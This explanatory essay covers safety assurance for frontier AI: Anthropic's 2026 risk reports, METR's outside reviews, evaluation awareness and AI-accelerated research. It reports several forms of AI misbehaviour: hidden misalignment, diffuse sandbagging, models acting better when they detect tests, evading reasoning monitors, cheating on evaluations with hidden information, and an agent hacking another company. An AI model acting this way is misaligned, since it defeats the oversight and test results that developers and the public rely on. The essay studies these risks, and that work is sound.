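Liu, Li and colleagues also argue that even a perfect AI checker would leave a gap in accountability. In medicine or law, somebody has to understand a decision and accept responsibility for it. This is a reason to keep people involved even if they are no more accurate than the checker. But their involvement can become a formality, since a person can approve a change without reading it and still be formally accountable for it.

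They propose reserving careful human review for what matters most, much as Wikipedia gives its full review to about 0.1% of articles, and recording what reviewers have confirmed so that others don't repeat the work. He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For a system that modifies itself, changes to its tests, its AI reviewers or its approval gate are strong candidates for the most careful review, because a mistake there weakens every later check. Reviewers also need to record which version of the system they examined.

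## Outside reviews of the strongest systems in use

Before a company runs an AI system, it has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough, which takes more than approving single answers or code changes. Anthropic has published its reasoning on this question since 2025, and METR, an outside American nonprofit, has reviewed it. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found serious faults in the evidence for them.

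### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write such cases for railways and nuclear plants. They start with a top claim, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. A good case also records what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons why some evidence might be wrong, or why the top claim might be false even if all the smaller claims are true.

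The water tank with an adjustable inlet valve could have this assurance case:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The tank will not overflow this year |
| Argument | The level cannot rise if at most 50 litres a minute flow in and the drain can remove at least 50 |
| Evidence | A proof that the controller never goes above setting 5, and a measurement of the drain in January |
| Doubts | Leaves may clog the drain after January, or somebody may fit a larger valve |

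The January measurement doesn't resolve the doubt about leaves, so the owner can either measure the drain every month or accept less confidence in the top claim. The doubt about the valve concerns a change that would make the whole case out of date.

If the top claim depends on every smaller claim being true, small doubts add up, as they do along a chain of overseers. Layered safeguards reduce the risk, because harm occurs only if every layer fails. They protect less if the same fault can defeat them all, as with Lean's two kernels.

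### Systems without a single function

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024) compare what is possible for AI with traditional assurance, which requires engineers to understand almost completely how each critical component behaves. Tests cannot replace that understanding when failures have to be extremely rare. For example, aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years.

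Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers do understand. A fixed limit on a tank's valve is one such guard. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise other vehicles, which itself relies on machine learning. Engineers can reduce the trust they place in that recognition by using several different systems and restricting each to narrow conditions.

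These methods depend on knowing what the system is for. The designer of a car's brakes can list the ways braking can go wrong, decide how rare each must be, and build safeguards against them. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list. A paragraph about a toxic chemical might help one reader handle it safely and help another poison someone. A safeguard would need to understand both chemistry and the reader's purpose to tell these cases apart, so it would have to be a similar AI system.

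Simple guards still work for limits that don't depend on meaning, such as a block on internet access. For other limits, developers have to base their case on what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether anyone would notice and stop it.

### Anthropic's case in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* makes an argument of this kind over 186 pages. Its first and most formal part covers misalignment, which here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument mainly concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2.

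In an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the danger that a model that writes much of a powerful organisation's critical code could use that access to plant security holes or manipulate decisions. It might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

The top claim in August was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was "low". Eight claims support it:

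| | Claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Harm to expect from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | The models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Harm to expect from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
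| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the important routes to catastrophe | Sufficiently |
| 8 | Risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

For general hidden misalignment to cause a catastrophe, a model must be misaligned in this way, be able to act on it, and get past the safeguards. Anthropic considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work in that case, so the argument depends heavily on the claims that such misalignment is very unlikely and that the models could not act covertly.

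Anthropic gives four arguments for the claim about general hidden misalignment. They draw on experience with its earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely". That step is reasonable only if the arguments are fairly independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start even and each argument cuts them to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four rested on the same mistaken assumption, they would count as one argument, and the probability would still be 25%.

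If developers reward a model for how its written reasoning looks, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning while acting for other reasons, so that anyone who later checks the reasoning will miss some signs of misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists this kind of grading pressure among the problems that the August report raises, along with an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

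There are two main kinds of safeguard. Asynchronous monitoring uses software to examine what the models have already done. Other measures block actions beforehand, such as security around the model's weights, isolated workspaces and reviews of proposed code. Asynchronous monitoring can stop a plan that takes weeks, but it comes too late for a single irreversible act. Anthropic therefore makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. It also addresses "diffuse sandbagging" separately, because a model that deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks might not look suspicious in any one of them.

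Anthropic lists four main doubts about its case. Models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find gaps in an argument about itself, but its approval adds little support, because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to approve.

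In February, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the change to "low", as well as Anthropic's disclosure that a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic thought its evidence on misalignment could still plausibly support the earlier rating, but it had become less willing to give the strongest reassurance as its models improved.

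### Why METR agreed

METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

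Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could therefore have been too confident in the safeguards.

Limited ability is a good reason to trust a system. If a program can't open files, nobody needs to establish its intentions before running it on a computer that holds secrets. But this reason lasts only as long as the limitation, which companies are working to remove. If the next model is much more able and the evidence about its aims and monitoring is unchanged, the same reasoning supports a higher risk rating, even though no test result is worse. When a system improves itself, each gain in general ability weakens this reason for trust a little more.

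The limitation is also becoming harder to demonstrate. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. When a model passes nearly every task, its score doesn't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

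METR could write longer tasks, but to measure how long people take, it would have to pay experts to spend days on each one, and models might improve again before it finished. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Anthropic would then need evidence of safety other than its models' limited ability. It could show that the models' aims are good, or that safeguards would stop the models if their aims were not. METR found neither established. Safeguards have already failed elsewhere. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI later slowed its development of new models.

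### A year of reviews

The October review was one of a series that began with a voluntary trial. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models in the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion. According to METR (2025), it read unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review changed as a result. Anthropic had shown METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

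In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. In its next review, in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, but criticised the argument for that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

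METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) widened the exercise to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a trial assessment of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate in ways the company did not intend. Comparing companies makes it easier to see whether a weak safeguard is one company's mistake or normal industry practice.

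| Review | Anthropic's rating | What METR could see | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on misalignment, October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Unredacted drafts and other private evidence | METR saw all the text that Anthropic redacted |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Very low, but not negligible | The unredacted report and other private material | Anthropic redacted parts of the public report |
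| Automated research, May 2026 | Very low | Additional private material | METR used some information the public lacked |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | None | Evidence from participating companies | None important to METR's conclusions, except where METR notes them |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Low | Anthropic's internal risk report only | None in METR's review |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | None | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

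Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and its comments did not change any conclusion. An unused veto can still matter, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften a judgement in advance. Nothing in this review suggests METR did so, given how critical it is.

The reviewers in the November study had far more access, but they could publish far less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

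Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason has some force even for people who care only about safety, but it leaves Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from secrecy, to decide how much secrecy safety requires.

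In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Instead, she wants outsiders to investigate particular questions and publish what they find, as scientists do. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't stand to profit from faster AI could challenge the conclusions. Publication would also let people judge the reviewers, since a lazy or overly friendly investigation looks much like a good one if people see only the verdict.

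In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes security specialists including John Strand, who hoped that other companies would do the same, and Jacob Krell, who welcomed the step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever they don't get to. Barnes told Business Insider that METR has also had trouble hiring enough researchers.

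### When a model can tell it is being tested

Access to test results helps only if the tests predict what a model will do in use. Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as an implausibly convenient chance to steal a password, a company whose staff have no history, or a format that resembles published tests. Researchers call a model's ability to detect these clues evaluation awareness. A model that detects them may behave better than it otherwise would.

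This can happen without deliberate deception by the model. Developers train models on scenarios that resemble their tests, so a model can learn to behave well in that kind of scenario without learning to behave well in general.

A model that recognises tests can pass them and still misbehave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises none of 300 test scenarios, evaluators have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad action. If it recognises nine scenarios in ten, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests drops to 0.1% and that chance falls to 26%. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate is still about 1%. Running more of the same tests would raise the chance of seeing a bad action only slowly, and wouldn't raise it at all if the model recognised every test.

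OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes the model's abilities and risks. The model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most other alignment tests, but it showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. The better workplace results could therefore come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

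Evaluators usually judge whether a model knows it is being tested by looking for remarks in its reasoning, such as a comment that the situation seems artificial. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so counting these remarks may understate how often it happens. Anthropic lists this among the doubts about its own case. The problem affects several of the eight claims at once, because tests supply evidence about both the models' abilities and their aims.

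A model could hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, or appear more able than it is by cheating. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly used hidden information to complete difficult evaluations, according to Business Standard.

Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems, because the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested. They are good evidence about common faults, such as failing to mention that a file was missing. They are much weaker evidence about actions a model would take only when the stakes were unusually high, because most ordinary work offers no opportunity for them.

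### AI that speeds up AI research

The self-rewriting agents in laboratory experiments left their language models unchanged. At the companies that build the leading models, AI now helps produce the next model, including its weights. This is the closest thing to self-improvement that anyone has observed in the strongest systems, though it isn't full self-modification because people still direct the work.

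From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much faster the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

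The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index for Anthropic's models has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

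METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part at first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that without them it is much easier to argue that the pace has hardly changed.

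Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. They are also compatible with model development going only about twice as fast overall. If AI made half the work of building a model 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would go 1.8 times as fast.

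The unchanged half would then limit any further gain, since even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed. METR looked for similar limits in computing power, data and research ideas, and saw no evidence of a significant one within the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that finding, and its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers instead of working alone, with some signs that this would soon change.

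METR says its estimate may be too low if recent growth is still speeding up or if the index misses effects on real work. It may also be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. A month later, according to The News International, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

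The two companies may have progressed at different speeds, but they also measured progress differently. No outside group has studied DeepMind the way METR studied Anthropic, so DeepMind is the only source for its figures. According to both accounts, a large share of AI-written code does not by itself show an equally large speedup in research.

### How long a review stays current

Faster progress shortens the useful life of a review by more than one might expect, because writing and checking the review also takes time. Suppose a review finds that a model is safe and will remain so until its abilities have advanced by as much as they used to in 12 months, and the review comes out three months after its evidence was gathered. It would stay useful for nine months after publication at the old pace, but for only three if progress were twice as fast.

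| Speed of progress | Time until the safety margin runs out | Time left when the review comes out |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 12 months | 9 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3 months |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | 1 month |
| Four times as fast | 3 months | None |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the margin lasts half as long, but the published review stays useful for only a third as long. If progress speeds up again while the reviewers are writing, the review's useful life shrinks further.

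Anthropic's August report described the situation on July 15, and METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date. At twice the earlier pace of progress, 97 days is equivalent to about six months. The Indian Express lists two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between August and October. METR agreed that the risk was low in July, but that agreement did not cover either model.

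A judgement about the speed of research became outdated in much the same way. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed from current models.

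Anthropic's February *Risk Report* set out a plan to publish such reports every three to six months. A fixed timetable suits a system that changes at a steady rate. When the rate is rising, it is safer to repeat the review whenever a new model is more capable than the last reviewed one by a set amount, and to finish before the company relies on the new model for sensitive work. In each repeat review, the test of whether an isolated workspace blocks internet access may need only a quick rerun, but the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm has to be made again from the start for every stronger model.
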